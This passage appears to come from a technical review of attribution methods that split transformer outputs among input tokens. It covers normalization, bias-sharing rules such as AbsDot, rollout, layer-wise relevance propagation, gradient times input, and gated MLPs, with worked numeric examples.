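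Some evidence on how much the divisor matters in practice comes from models without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalization from the GPT-2 models. The loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. They then tested two interpretability techniques on the modified models:

- Direct logit attribution measures how much a component, such as an attention head, adds directly to the score of an output token. Without normalization, it gives the exact direct effect, because there is no final divisor to freeze.
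- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one replaced an internal value. Its accuracy did not improve significantly.

The small rise in loss suggests that GPT-2 doesn't need a divisor that changes with the text. But the patching result suggests that much of that technique's error comes from the remaining nonlinear parts of the network, so removing the divisor would not eliminate it. Both techniques assign credit to components rather than tokens, so the results apply to token contributions only by analogy.

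### RMSNorm

Many recent models use RMSNorm, which neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias. It divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, and multiplies by γ. Hong and colleagues write this in *DePass* as one diagonal matrix for each position i:

Aᵢ = diag(γ / RMS(xᵢ))

The method computes Aᵢ from the whole vector xᵢ and multiplies every token's contribution by Aᵢ. In the two-token example, the root mean square of (5, 1, 5, 1) is about 3.61. Leaving out γ, A's contribution becomes (1.39, 0, 0.55, 0.28) and B's becomes (0, 0.28, 0.83, 0). Entries that were zero stay zero, whereas subtracting the mean in ordinary layer normalization gave B a negative first entry. But RMS(xᵢ) is still frozen, so the objection in the example with C applies here too. The *DePass* equations contain no biases, so Hong and colleagues do not need a rule for them.

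### Where biases enter

In a BERT layer, the attention block has biases in its value and output transformations, each of the two normalizations adds a β, and the MLP block adds b₁ before the activation function and b₂ after it. The biases in the query and key transformations affect only the attention weights, which are already frozen.

Modarressi and colleagues show that the value and output biases of an attention block together add one fixed vector at every position. Each head adds its value bias once for every token it attends to, scaled by that token's attention weight. These weights sum to one, so the total is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. With these biases combined, each layer has five bias vectors, or sixty in the twelve layers of BERT-base.

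In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues left the value bias inside each token's contribution instead of combining it in this way, so a token with an attention weight of 0.75 received three quarters of that head's value bias. They omitted β, reasoning that it affects neither what a position receives from other tokens nor what it keeps from its own vector.

### Dropping biases or keeping them separate

The simplest treatment is to leave all biases out of the contributions, which Modarressi and colleagues call NoBias, but this breaks completeness. Suppose the 0.5 in the GELU example from the previous section came from the bias b₁ instead of a third token. The ratio rule gives 1.68 to A, −1.26 to B and 0.42 to the bias. Without the bias's part, the tokens' contributions add up to 0.42, half of the neuron's output of 0.84.

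In their later paper on MLP blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues keep the biases in a separate term and carry it through the network alongside the tokens' contributions. At each normalization, they subtract the term's mean, divide the term by the same s(y) as the tokens' contributions, and add β to it. At the activation function, the term receives a share of each neuron's output, as each token does. Oh and Schuler treat their bias-like term the same way at each normalization.

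This treatment satisfies completeness without crediting any token with a parameter of the network. The separate term starts from fixed parameters, but it varies with the text because every later layer applies text-dependent attention weights, divisors and gates to it. The term is also a part of the output that no token explains, and the method does not limit its size.

### Sharing biases out with AbsDot

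*DecompX* divides each bias vector among the tokens with a rule called AbsDot. Let zₖ be token k's contribution just before the network adds the bias b. Token k receives the fraction

ωₖ = |b · zₖ| / Σⱼ |b · zⱼ|

of the bias, so its contribution becomes zₖ + ωₖ · b. The fractions add up to one, so the full bias enters the sum.

For example, let A contribute (4, 1) and B contribute (−1.5, −0.25), and let the bias be (1, 2). The dot product of the bias with A's contribution is 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6, and with B's it is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2. The absolute values are 6 and 2, so A receives 75% of the bias, or (0.75, 1.5), and B receives 25%, or (0.25, 0.5).

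| Treatment | A | B | Separate term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the bias | (4, 1) | (−1.5, −0.25) | none | (2.5, 0.75) |
| Keep it separate | (4, 1) | (−1.5, −0.25) | (1, 2) | (3.5, 2.75) |
| AbsDot | (4.75, 2.5) | (−1.25, 0.25) | none | (3.5, 2.75) |

Whether the bias is kept separate or divided among the tokens, the total is the true vector, (3.5, 2.75), but B's contribution differs. If the model's score depended only on the second entry, B would lower it by 0.25 when the bias is separate and raise it by 0.25 under AbsDot.

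A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The length of b appears in every term of the formula and cancels, so a token's fraction depends on the length of its contribution and on how closely it aligns with the bias. Modarressi and colleagues argue that the bias affects long, well-aligned contributions most. They considered using the cosine alone, but a token with almost no contribution, such as padding, could then receive a large part of the bias. In the example, a third token with the contribution (0.01, 0.02) would point exactly along the bias and receive 45% of it under the cosine rule, compared with 0.6% under AbsDot. Using length alone would assign a large fraction to a long contribution at right angles to the bias, which receives nothing under AbsDot.

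The absolute value keeps each fraction between 0 and 1. With signed dot products, A would receive 150% of the bias and B −50%, and the denominator would be zero if the products cancelled. The drawback of the absolute value is that a contribution that opposes the bias gets the same fraction as one that supports it equally strongly, so B receives a quarter of the bias even though it points away from it.

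One could also argue from length that the bias affects short contributions most, because adding the same vector changes a short contribution proportionally more than a long one. Dividing the bias equally would also satisfy completeness, as would dividing it in proportion to attention weights, which Kobayashi and colleagues did for the value bias. Modarressi and colleagues chose AbsDot on the basis of "preliminary quantitative findings", for which they give no figures, and they note that other techniques are possible. AbsDot is therefore a convention, and there is no basis in the network's arithmetic for preferring it to the alternatives.

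*DecompX* applies the rule again at every bias vector, using the token contributions at that point. Any part of a bias that a token has already received counts toward its contribution, so it affects how much of the next bias the token gets. Each token's fraction is also the same for every entry of a bias vector. Since b₁ has one entry per neuron, a token can receive part of the bias of a neuron to which it contributed nothing. The ratio rule then carries that part through the activation function.

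### Do biases change the quality of the explanations?

Modarressi and colleagues compared *DecompX* with and without biases on versions of BERT-base fine-tuned for four classification tasks. They masked the tokens with the highest contributions in each text, then measured AOPC, the average drop in the probability of the predicted class (higher is better), and the model's accuracy on the masked texts (lower is better). They averaged both metrics over several masking percentages.

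| Dataset | Task | AOPC with biases | AOPC without | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.627 | 0.635 | 40.80% | 39.95% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.703 | 0.705 | 32.64% | 32.55% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.453 | 0.437 | 57.50% | 58.66% |
| HateXplain | Hate speech detection | 0.612 | 0.615 | 38.71% | 38.73% |

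Leaving the biases out gives a slightly higher AOPC on three of the four datasets. Including them gives a higher AOPC on QNLI, where the difference is largest (0.016). On accuracy, each version does better on two datasets. The differences are small and the table has no error bars, so the results don't show that either version ranks tokens better.

Modarressi and colleagues keep the biases to make the scores easier for people to read. The tokens' scores for a class then add up to the model's score for that class. They say that this "fixes the origin", so that a positive score means the token supports the label and a negative score means it opposes it. They illustrate this with one text from MNLI, whose tokens rank in the same order with and without biases but have clearer signs with them.

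Their other reason concerns the separator token, which BERT places at the end of each sentence and has no meaning of its own. When biases are left out, this token receives a disproportionately large score, and AbsDot corrects this. They do not explain how. One possibility is that the separator has long contributions, so AbsDot assigns it much of each bias, and these biases point against its contributions and partly cancel them.

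The masking test could not have detected either benefit. It uses only the ranking of the tokens by score, so scores that rank the tokens identically get the same result even if their signs differ. It also never masks special tokens such as the separator, so a wrong score for one of them has no effect on the result.

The argument about signs supports including the biases in some form, but not AbsDot in particular. A separate bias term also makes the total match the model's score, and it keeps each token's sign from depending on how the biases are shared among tokens. In the two-token example, B's sign in the second entry depends entirely on how the biases are shared. The same can happen in a real explanation to any token whose score is small compared with its share of the biases.

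## How are contributions carried through every layer to the model's output?

*DecompX* keeps a full vector for every pair of position and input token, passes all these vectors through every layer, and turns them into scores only at the model's output. If the network has no biases, or the method keeps them separate, one backward pass per output gives the same token scores.

### The DecompX algorithm

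An ordinary run of the model supplies the values that the method freezes: the attention weights, the standard deviation at each normalization and the ratio g(S)/S of each neuron. For BERT, the method then takes these steps for every position i and input token k:

1. At the embeddings, set c(i,k) to the position's vector x(i) if i = k, and to zero otherwise.
2. For each attention head, add up α(i,j) · V · c(j,k) over all positions j, then add the results of all heads.
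3. Add the old c(i,k), for the residual connection.
4. Subtract the result's own mean, divide by the frozen standard deviation of the whole vector at position i, and multiply by γ. This gives z(i,k).
5. Multiply z(i,k) by W₁, multiply each neuron's entry by that neuron's frozen ratio at position i, and multiply by W₂.
6. Add z(i,k) and normalize again as in step 4. The result is the c(i,k) of the next layer.

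The method repeats steps 2 to 6 in every layer and adds AbsDot shares at the five points where a layer has biases. For GPT-2, the normalization steps follow the pre-norm order instead.

After every step, the contributions at a position must add up to the vector the model computed there. Checking this is a useful test of the code, but it doesn't show that the contributions are assigned to the right tokens, because every complete rule passes the test.

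In BERT and GPT-2, a token's embedding combines the word with its position in the text. The method starts by crediting both to the token, as do Oh and Schuler, so a token's score can't show whether the word itself mattered or only its position.

### What rollout loses

Rollout also covers the whole model, but it reduces each contribution vector to one number per layer and multiplies the resulting tables together. In the two-token example from the first section, the vector at B's position after the MLP block and its residual connection was (3.6, 6), with (3.6, 0) from A and (0, 6) from B. Measured by vector length, A's share is 37.5% and B's is 62.5%.

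Suppose a head in the next layer attends only to B's position, and its matrix V keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. The head outputs (3.6, 0), all of which comes from A. Rollout multiplies the earlier shares by an attention weight of 1, so it still gives A 37.5% and B 62.5%. This error arises because the shares are based on length, and the length of a contribution doesn't depend on which coordinate it lies in, while the next layer's output does. The shares already include the MLP block, so omitting it isn't the cause.

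Rollout also misses cancellation between layers. If token A reaches a position by two routes that deliver (2, 0) and (−2, 0), its total contribution there is zero, but rollout counts both routes because it adds up positive numbers. Its result is one row of positive shares per position, so it is the same for every class the model could predict and can't show that a token counted against the prediction.

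ALTI-Logit, a successor of ALTI, avoids part of this problem. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain how it works. The method splits the output score exactly into the amounts that each attention block and each MLP block adds to it. It then divides each attention block's amount among the input tokens with the help of multiplied token maps. It does not divide the MLP blocks' amounts any further. The complete sum is therefore

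output score = Σ (token scores) + Σ (MLP blocks' amounts)

apart from biases. The MLP blocks appear in the total, but their part of the score remains with the position where the model makes its prediction, so the token scores cover only what arrived through attention.

### Classification heads

BERT classifies a text using only the last layer's vector for the special classification token, which comes first in the input. A component called the pooler multiplies this vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. A second matrix turns the pooler's output into one score per class, called a logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

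Since tanh passes through the origin and never decreases, the ratio rule applies to it without exceptions. Suppose a pooler has one neuron and no biases. Token A contributes 1.5 to the neuron's pre-activation and token B contributes −0.5, so the sum is 1 and the output is tanh(1) = 0.762. The ratio of output to input is also 0.762. The class weights are 2 for the first class and −2 for the second.

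| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pre-activation | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| After tanh (× 0.762) | 1.14 | −0.38 | 0.76 |
| First class (× 2) | +2.28 | −0.76 | 1.52 |
| Second class (× −2) | −2.28 | +0.76 | −1.52 |

A supports the first class and B opposes it, and the scores add up to the logits. A real pooler in BERT-base has 768 neurons, and the class weights add their results together. This final step replaces the vector lengths that rollout relies on. The class weights determine how much each direction of a contribution matters to the decision, so the method needs no separate measure of size.

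The scores measure contributions to the logits, but probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the example, if a third token added 5 to both logits, it would have the largest score for both classes but no effect on either probability. With two classes, the difference between the logits is therefore more informative. Here it is 3.05, which gives the first class a probability of about 95%. A contributes 4.57 to this difference and B contributes −1.52. When Arras and colleagues test whether a model chooses the singular or the plural form of a verb, they split the difference between the two forms' logits among the tokens.

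The ratio rule isn't suited to splitting the probability itself, because the softmax doesn't return zero for an input of zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes the same problem for a sigmoid output and instead computes attributions for the number before the final nonlinearity.

### Question answering

Some models answer a question by marking a stretch of a given text. Their head computes a start score and an end score for each position by taking the dot product of the position's final vector with a fixed weight vector for each score. Token k contributes w · c(i,k) to the start score of position i, where w is the start weight vector, and the end score works the same way. The head has no activation function, so dividing its scores among tokens needs no further rule.

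If the marked answer is "Bram Stoker", the start score belongs to "Bram" and the end score to "Stoker". A token in the question can contribute differently to each score, because the scores are computed from vectors at different positions. BERT scores a whole answer by adding its start and end scores, so a token's contribution to the answer is the sum of its contributions to both. Subtracting the token's contribution to a rival answer gives its contribution to the score difference between the two answers.

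### Next-word scores

A language model such as GPT-2 multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one row for every token (word or word piece) in its vocabulary, which gives one logit per possible next token. After the last normalization, the method multiplies each contribution vector by the same matrix, so every input token gets a contribution to the logit of every possible next token.

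Hong and colleagues read out their contribution vectors in this way. For a text that ends with "Berlin, the capital of", their method scores the contributions to the output "Germany" at 5.27 for "capital", 3.48 for "Berlin" and 1.14 for "artist".

Oh and Schuler go a step further and compute what the model would predict if one token's contribution were missing from the final sum. They subtract token k's contributions from the logits of all vocabulary words and apply the softmax again:

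P(next word without k) = softmax(z − z′ₖ)

Here z is the vector of logits and z′ₖ is token k's part of it. Their importance measure, ΔLP, is the base-2 log of the next word's original probability minus the base-2 log of its probability without k. The example below has two input tokens, a bias-like term and a three-word vocabulary.

| | hospital | school | river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A's contribution | 2 | 0 | 0 |
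| Token B's contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias-like term | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Logits | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Probabilities without A | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Probabilities without B | 84% | 11% | 4% |

Removing A halves the probability of "hospital", so A's ΔLP is 1. B also adds to the logit of "hospital", but it adds the same amount to every word's logit, so its ΔLP is 0. ΔLP therefore avoids the problem that logits have no fixed origin.

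When a predicted word consists of several tokens, their ΔLP values can be added, because the log probability of a word is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. When a context word consists of several tokens, all of their contributions can be subtracted at once. ΔLP also avoids a problem with gradients, which are close to zero for every context token when the model is almost certain of the next word. ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms across about 163 million pairs of context token and predicted token in one collection of texts and 26 million in another.

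Oh and Schuler applied the measure to the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, an open language model from Meta. For each of 162,882 predicted words, they took the context word with the highest ΔLP and tested which properties of the word pair explained the size of the ΔLP. Frequent co-occurrence, as with "wedding" and "groom", had the strongest effect, followed by grammatical dependency. Reference to the same person or thing added very little. When they used ΔLP to pick out words that depend grammatically on each other, 56% of the choices were correct, compared with 29% for random choice. For pronouns, the word with the highest ΔLP was an earlier mention of the same person only 27% of the time, while choosing the most recent pronoun was right 37% of the time.

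ΔLP measures the effect of removing a token's contribution, not the token itself. The attention weights, the divisors and the slopes of the activation functions keep the values they had with the token present. The bias-like term, which also depends on the token, stays in the sum.

### The frozen network is a linear map

Each step of the algorithm multiplies a contribution by numbers that do not depend on which token it came from. Attention weights, V, the subtraction of the mean, the divisor, γ, W₁, the activation ratios and W₂ are all matrices or single factors, once the frozen values are in place. A chain of matrix multiplications is one matrix multiplication. So the final vector at position i is

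x(i) = Σₖ J(i,k) · x₀(k) + Σₗ B(i,l) · bₗ

where x₀(k) is the embedding of token k, bₗ are the network's biases, and J and B are matrices that the frozen values determine. The matrix J(i,k) depends on the whole text, but it acts only on token k's embedding.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) proved this for transformers with ReLU in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*. They showed, one operation at a time, that if the vectors entering an operation have this form, the vectors leaving it do too. For ReLU, the frozen ratios form a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, which keeps the values of some neurons and sets the others to zero.

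They also proved that the resulting split is unique under two conditions. First, each input embedding must be assigned entirely to its own group of tokens. Second, the split must follow addition and matrix multiplication, so that splitting a sum gives the same result as summing the splits, and multiplying a vector by a matrix multiplies each of its parts by the same matrix. Two methods that meet these conditions can therefore differ only in what they freeze and how they assign the bias term.

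Yang and colleagues regarded GELU as incompatible with their theory, so to explain RoBERTa, which uses GELU, they replaced it with ReLU and trained the model further. This reduced accuracy on small datasets. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 56.3%, and it recovered to 77.3% only after an additional round of training on masked-word prediction. The replacement isn't necessary, because freezing GELU's gate also gives a diagonal matrix, with entries between 0 and 1, so the linear form holds for the original model on the given input.

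Yang and colleagues also tested the effects that freezing ignores. They computed gradients of the output with respect to the input twice, first letting them flow only through the attention weights and normalization divisors, then only through the vectors that these weights and divisors scale.

| Average size of the gradient | SST-2 | IMDB | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through attention weights and divisors | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 2.26 |
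| Through the vectors | 10.35 | 1.55 | 15.05 |

On the film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB, the ignored route is negligible by this measure. In translation, it is about 15% as large as the other route. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an embedding, and deleting a word is a large change. Attention weights can be insensitive to tiny changes in a word's embedding and still shift when the word is deleted.

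*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), another title of the work on equivalent linear mappings described earlier, computes the matrices J themselves for models of up to 70 billion parameters. These models have no biases in their linear layers, so the second sum in the equation disappears. In one example, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters predicts "most" after the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". The matrices have very low rank, meaning that a few directions carry almost all of their effect, and the strongest output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "one". The relative error rises from about one in a million with 32-bit numbers to about one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers.

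### One backward pass gives the same token scores

The gradient of a score with respect to an embedding shows how fast the score changes as each entry of the embedding changes. Deep-learning software computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass, which takes about as long as running the model. Gradient times input is an attribution method that multiplies each entry of an embedding by its gradient and adds up the products.

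In the frozen network, gradient times input gives exactly the token contributions. Let the score be w · x(i), where w holds the weights of one class or one vocabulary word. Its gradient with respect to x₀(k) is J(i,k)ᵀ · w, where ᵀ marks the transposed matrix. Multiplying by the embedding gives

x₀(k) · J(i,k)ᵀ · w = w · J(i,k) · x₀(k)

and the right-hand side is the contribution of token k to the score. If the network has no biases, these values add up to the whole score. A classification head fits the same scheme, with the ratio of each tanh neuron frozen too.

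The gradient of the original network does not have this property. In the pooler example, the slope of tanh at 1 is 0.42, whereas the ratio is 0.762.

| | A | B | Sum | Actual logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ratio frozen | 2.28 | −0.76 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 1.26 | −0.42 | 0.84 | 1.52 |

The missing 0.68 is the intercept of the tangent line, multiplied by the class weight. If one freezes the attention weights and the divisors but not the activation functions, the backward pass uses the slope g′(S) at each neuron. Gradient times input then gives the same token contributions as Oh and Schuler's method, without the bias-like term.

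The change takes a few lines of code. Deep-learning libraries have an operation, usually called "detach", that keeps a number's value but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) applies it to the attention weights and the normalization divisors, then runs ordinary gradient times input. This is at least as fast as the unmodified method, and typically faster, because the backward pass has fewer paths to compute. Computing GELU as S · Φ(S) and detaching Φ(S) adds the ratio rule and avoids dividing by a pre-activation near zero.

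### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The same scores result from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015 for image classifiers. LRP starts with the output score, calls it relevance and passes it down the network. At a linear layer that computes zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

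Implementations add a very small number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. At an activation function, LRP uses the identity rule, which gives the neuron's input all the relevance of its output. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) observes that most methods in this family do this even when the activation function isn't piecewise linear.

The identity rule and the rule for linear layers together are equivalent to the ratio rule, so they account for the activation function. Suppose a neuron's output g(S) has relevance a · g(S), where a is the frozen gradient from the layers above. The identity rule assigns all of this relevance to the pre-activation S. The rule for linear layers then assigns the fraction sⱼ/S to token j, which receives a · sⱼ · g(S)/S. In the pooler example, the first class has a logit of 1.52, and the identity rule assigns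 all of it to the pre-activation, which is 1. Token A then receives 1.5/1 of the logit, or 2.28, and token B receives −0.5/1, or −0.76.

*Not Just a Black Box* showed that LRP reduces to ordinary gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the biases. ReLU, for example, has a slope equal to its ratio of output to input, so nothing has to be frozen. For GELU and tanh the slope and ratio differ, so the equivalence requires a modified gradient in which the ratio is frozen. Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for this version and use it to implement LRP. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) freezes the attention weights, uses the proportional rule elsewhere, and notes that the resulting rules match the linearized transformers of Elhage and colleagues.

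Relevance propagation thus includes MLP blocks in principle. According to Arras and colleagues, however, its first transformer implementations, in 2022, left out the redistribution through the MLP block's activation function, and the first complete one appeared in 2023. AttnLRP, a later variant, also propagates relevance through the attention weights instead of treating them as constants, so its scores differ from those of *DecompX* even in a network without biases.

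### Biases and the backward pass

In LRP, the bias bⱼ is part of the denominator zⱼ, but its share of the relevance is not assigned to any input, so it is missing from the token scores. Gradient times input in the frozen network also leaves out the bias, since it returns only the first sum in the equation for x(i). In both cases the token scores equal those of a forward method that keeps a separate bias term, and their sum differs from the output score by exactly that term. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero as a check on an LRP implementation, because the relevance scores must then add up to the logit.

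This equivalence does not hold for AbsDot, which gives token k a fraction of each bias that depends on the absolute value of b · zₖ. Computing that fraction requires the vector zₖ of every token at that point in the network. A backward pass holds one gradient per position, shared by all tokens, and never computes these vectors.

The absolute value also makes one token's share of the bias depend on how the tokenizer splits other words. In the example from the previous section, the bias was (1, 2), and the dot products were 6 for A and −2 for B, which gave A 75% of the bias. Suppose A is a word that the tokenizer splits into two pieces, which contribute (5, 2) and (−1, −1). These add up to the same (4, 1), but their dot products are 9 and −3. The pieces now receive 64% and 21% of the bias, or 86% together, and B's share falls from 25% to 14%.

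Yang and colleagues call the missing property group additivity and study it for their own bias rule. In their view, the bias term should represent what the model would guess without any input, so the bias's part of a ReLU neuron's output should not depend on the tokens. They set that part to the ReLU of the bias's contribution to the pre-activation and divide the rest of the output among the tokens. If token A supplies 3, token B supplies 1 and the bias supplies −1, the neuron's output is 3. The bias term is ReLU(−1) = 0, so the tokens' shares must total 3, although the tokens supplied 4.

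Dividing the −1 in proportion to the signed shares, 3 and 1, leaves A with 2.25 and B with 0.75. Yang and colleagues proved that this signed division is the only continuous one that satisfies group additivity, while dividing in proportion to absolute values violates it. But the signed fractions become very large when the tokens' shares nearly cancel, so Yang and colleagues use absolute values in those cases.

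The signed version also remains compatible with a backward pass. It multiplies each token's share by the same number,

(ReLU(S) − ReLU(s_b)) / (S − s_b)

where s_b is the bias's part of the pre-activation. In the example this is (3 − 0)/4 = 0.75. The number is the average slope of the activation function between s_b and S, so the rule amounts to integrated gradients with the bias as the starting point instead of zero. One extra vector per position, for the bias term, is enough to compute these multipliers before the backward pass.

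In their masking tests, reassigning part of the bias raised AOPC from 48.9 to 57.7 on SST-2, from 81.6 to 87.1 on IMDB and from 67.0 to 68.0 on translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect was much larger than the one Modarressi and colleagues found when they added biases to *DecompX*. The two experiments used different models, activation functions and bias rules, so it is unclear whether the rule or the model explains the difference.

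### What the forward computation adds and costs

Since the frozen network is linear, the forward method amounts to running it once per token, each time keeping only that token's embedding and setting all other embeddings and the biases to zero. For a text of N tokens, this takes roughly as much arithmetic as N ordinary runs, and the method stores N vectors at each position instead of one. In BERT-base, which has a maximum of 512 tokens and vectors of 768 entries, an ordinary layer output has about 393,000 numbers. The contributions have about 201 million, which take up 0.8 gigabytes in 32-bit format. Inside the MLP block, where there are four times as many neurons as vector entries, they take up 3.2 gigabytes unless the program handles the tokens in batches. Language models that attend only to the current and earlier tokens need about half as much, because a token contributes nothing to earlier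 positions.

Oh and Schuler add a practical reason why the decomposition is slow. Software libraries have highly optimized routines for matrix multiplication, which the decomposition has to break up.

For a single output score, a backward pass is therefore far cheaper. The forward method becomes worthwhile when one needs many outputs.

| Result wanted | Backward passes | Decomposed forward passes |
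|---|---|---|
| Token scores for one class | 1 | 1 |
| Token scores for the actual next word at each of N positions | N | 1 |
| ΔLP of all context tokens for one predicted word | one per entry of the final vector | 1 |
| Full contribution vectors at every layer and position | one per entry of each vector | 1 |

The third row is less obvious. ΔLP requires each token's contribution to the logits of the whole vocabulary, because the softmax involves them all. We can recover these from the contributions to the final vector, but that takes one backward pass per entry, or 768 passes in a model the size of the smallest OPT.

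Yang and colleagues measured the average time per text on a single graphics card for their forward decomposition, for leaving out one token at a time, and for integrated gradients on the whole model.

| Seconds per text | SST-2 | IMDB | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, biases separate | 0.06 | 0.82 | 1.31 |
| Decomposition, biases partly reassigned | 0.06 | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| Leaving out one token at a time | 0.38 | 3.09 | 21.23 |
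| Integrated gradients | 1.04 | 58.11 | 108.46 |
| Relevance propagation, 2021 version | 3.28 | failed | 122.29 |

The forward method is fast compared with methods that need many runs of the model. But the comparison leaves out gradient times input in the frozen network, which would give the scores in the first row with one backward pass. Yang and colleagues note that the gradient equals their matrices, but use this only to support their choice of what to freeze. Relevance propagation is slow in the comparison because it uses an implementation by Voita, Sennrich and Titov, which Yang and colleagues describe as having exponential complexity. The version with detached values does not have this problem.

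The forward method's main addition is the intermediate contributions. Hong and colleagues used them to find which words in a prompt push a model towards a false answer. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a direction in the model's internal vectors, to detect untruthful content. They then split the probe's score at each position among the input tokens and masked the tokens that moved it most towards untruthful.

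Llama-2-7b-chat answered 57.5% of questions correctly without misinformation in the prompt and 10.2% with it. Masking by contributions raised accuracy with misinformation to 43.1%, while TACS, an existing method that masks tokens whose own vectors a probe classifies as untruthful, raised it to 25.7%. Masking by contributions did better than TACS in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset that Hong and colleagues tested, and worse for two Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that tracing a misleading signal to its source tokens is often more useful than finding the tokens whose vectors carry it.

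A backward pass from the probe could give similar scores for one position and layer at a time, but not with Hong and colleagues' method. Their softmax rule, like AbsDot, needs every token's share at each neuron before it can divide the output, so it works only in the forward direction.

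## How are the gated MLPs of current language models handled?

Llama, Qwen, Mistral and most other current language models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's output is the product of two sums. The ratio rule can divide each sum among the tokens, but not the product when one token supplies the first factor and another supplies the second. Some published methods give all the credit to the tokens in one factor, and others give half to each factor.

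### A product of two sums

The common form of gated MLP is SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer introduced in 2020. It has three matrices instead of two:

MLP(h) = W_D · (SiLU(W_G · h) ⊙ (W_U · h))

For each neuron, the gate matrix W_G produces a pre-activation S, and the "up" matrix W_U produces a value v. The neuron outputs SiLU(S) · v, and the "down" matrix W_D turns the outputs of all neurons into a vector of the original length. Gemma 3 uses GELU instead of SiLU.

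In an ungated block, SiLU already acts as a gate, but it computes the gate from the same number it scales. In SwiGLU, the gate SiLU(S) scales a different number. SiLU(S) can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, since it grows without bound as S rises and is slightly negative when S is negative, with a minimum of about −0.28.

In a gated MLP, token j has a share sⱼ of each neuron's gate pre-activation and a share vⱼ of its value. Suppose token A contributes 2 to the value and nothing to the gate, while token B contributes 1 to the gate's pre-activation and nothing to the value. SiLU(1) is 0.731, so the neuron outputs 2 × 0.731 = 1.46. A method that freezes the gate at 0.731 credits all 1.46 to A, while one that splits the product equally credits 0.73 to each token.

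The first answer treats the gate as given and credits the token whose content passed through it. This is useful for tracing where the information that a neuron writes came from, but it leaves out B's role in letting that information through. The second answer reflects that the neuron needs both tokens, since its output would be zero if either were removed. However, removing either token lowers the output by 1.46, not by the 0.73 credited to it. The two removal effects add up to twice the output, so a method that satisfies completeness cannot credit both tokens with their full removal effect.

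The equal split is also the Shapley value in this example, with zero as the baseline. The first token added changes nothing and the second adds 1.46, so each token's average is 0.73. The equal split depends on SiLU being zero at zero. If the gate used a sigmoid, which is 0.5 at zero, the output would still be 1.46, but A alone would produce 1. The Shapley values would be 1.23 for A and 0.23 for B.

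### One formula for the published rules

Most published rules for gated MLPs fit one formula with a weight μ between 0 and 1. It applies the ratio rule to the gate, and since SiLU(S)/S is sigmoid(S), token j's contribution is

rⱼ = μ · vⱼ · SiLU(S) + (1 − μ) · sⱼ · sigmoid(S) · v

The first term is the token's credit through the value, and the second is its credit through the gate. The first terms sum over the tokens to μ times the neuron's output and the second terms to 1 − μ times it, so completeness holds for every μ. Setting μ to 1 freezes the gate, and setting it to 0.5 splits the credit equally between the value and the gate.

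In practice, a token usually contributes to both factors. In a second example, A supplies 2 to the gate and 1 to the value, and B supplies −1 to the gate and 1 to the value. The gate's pre-activation is again 1 and the value is again 2, so the output is still 1.46.

| Rule | A, first example | B, first example | A, second example | B, second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate (μ = 1) | 1.46 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
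| Freeze the value (μ = 0) | 0 | 1.46 | 2.92 | −1.46 |
| Split equally (μ = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.83 | −0.37 |
| Shapley value | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.75 | −0.28 |

Freezing the gate gives the two tokens in the second example equal contributions because they supply the same value. But B partly closes the gate, so removing B would raise the output from 1.46 to 1.76. The equal split and the Shapley value both give B a negative contribution.

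The equal split and the Shapley value differ here because the gate's slope changes with S. If sigmoid(S) is frozen at 0.731, the output becomes 0.731 · S · v, a constant times two sums over tokens. The Shapley value of this simplified neuron is exactly the equal split, because it divides the credit for each product of one token's gate share and another token's value evenly between the two tokens.

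### Do integrated gradients cover SwiGLU?

Kobayashi and colleagues write that their integrated-gradients split works for any activation function that passes through the origin and is differentiable in practice, and they list SwiGLU as an example. But the split covers only the SiLU inside SwiGLU. Their derivation treats a neuron's output as a function of one number, the sum of the tokens' shares, while a SwiGLU neuron has two such sums and multiplies the SiLU of one (the gate) by the other (the value). Their formula can divide the SiLU of the gate sum among the tokens, but it doesn't determine how much of the product to credit to the gate and how much to the value.

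One could extend the method by moving both sums from zero to their actual values together. The result has the form given above, with

μ = ∫₀¹ SiLU(tS) dt / SiLU(S)

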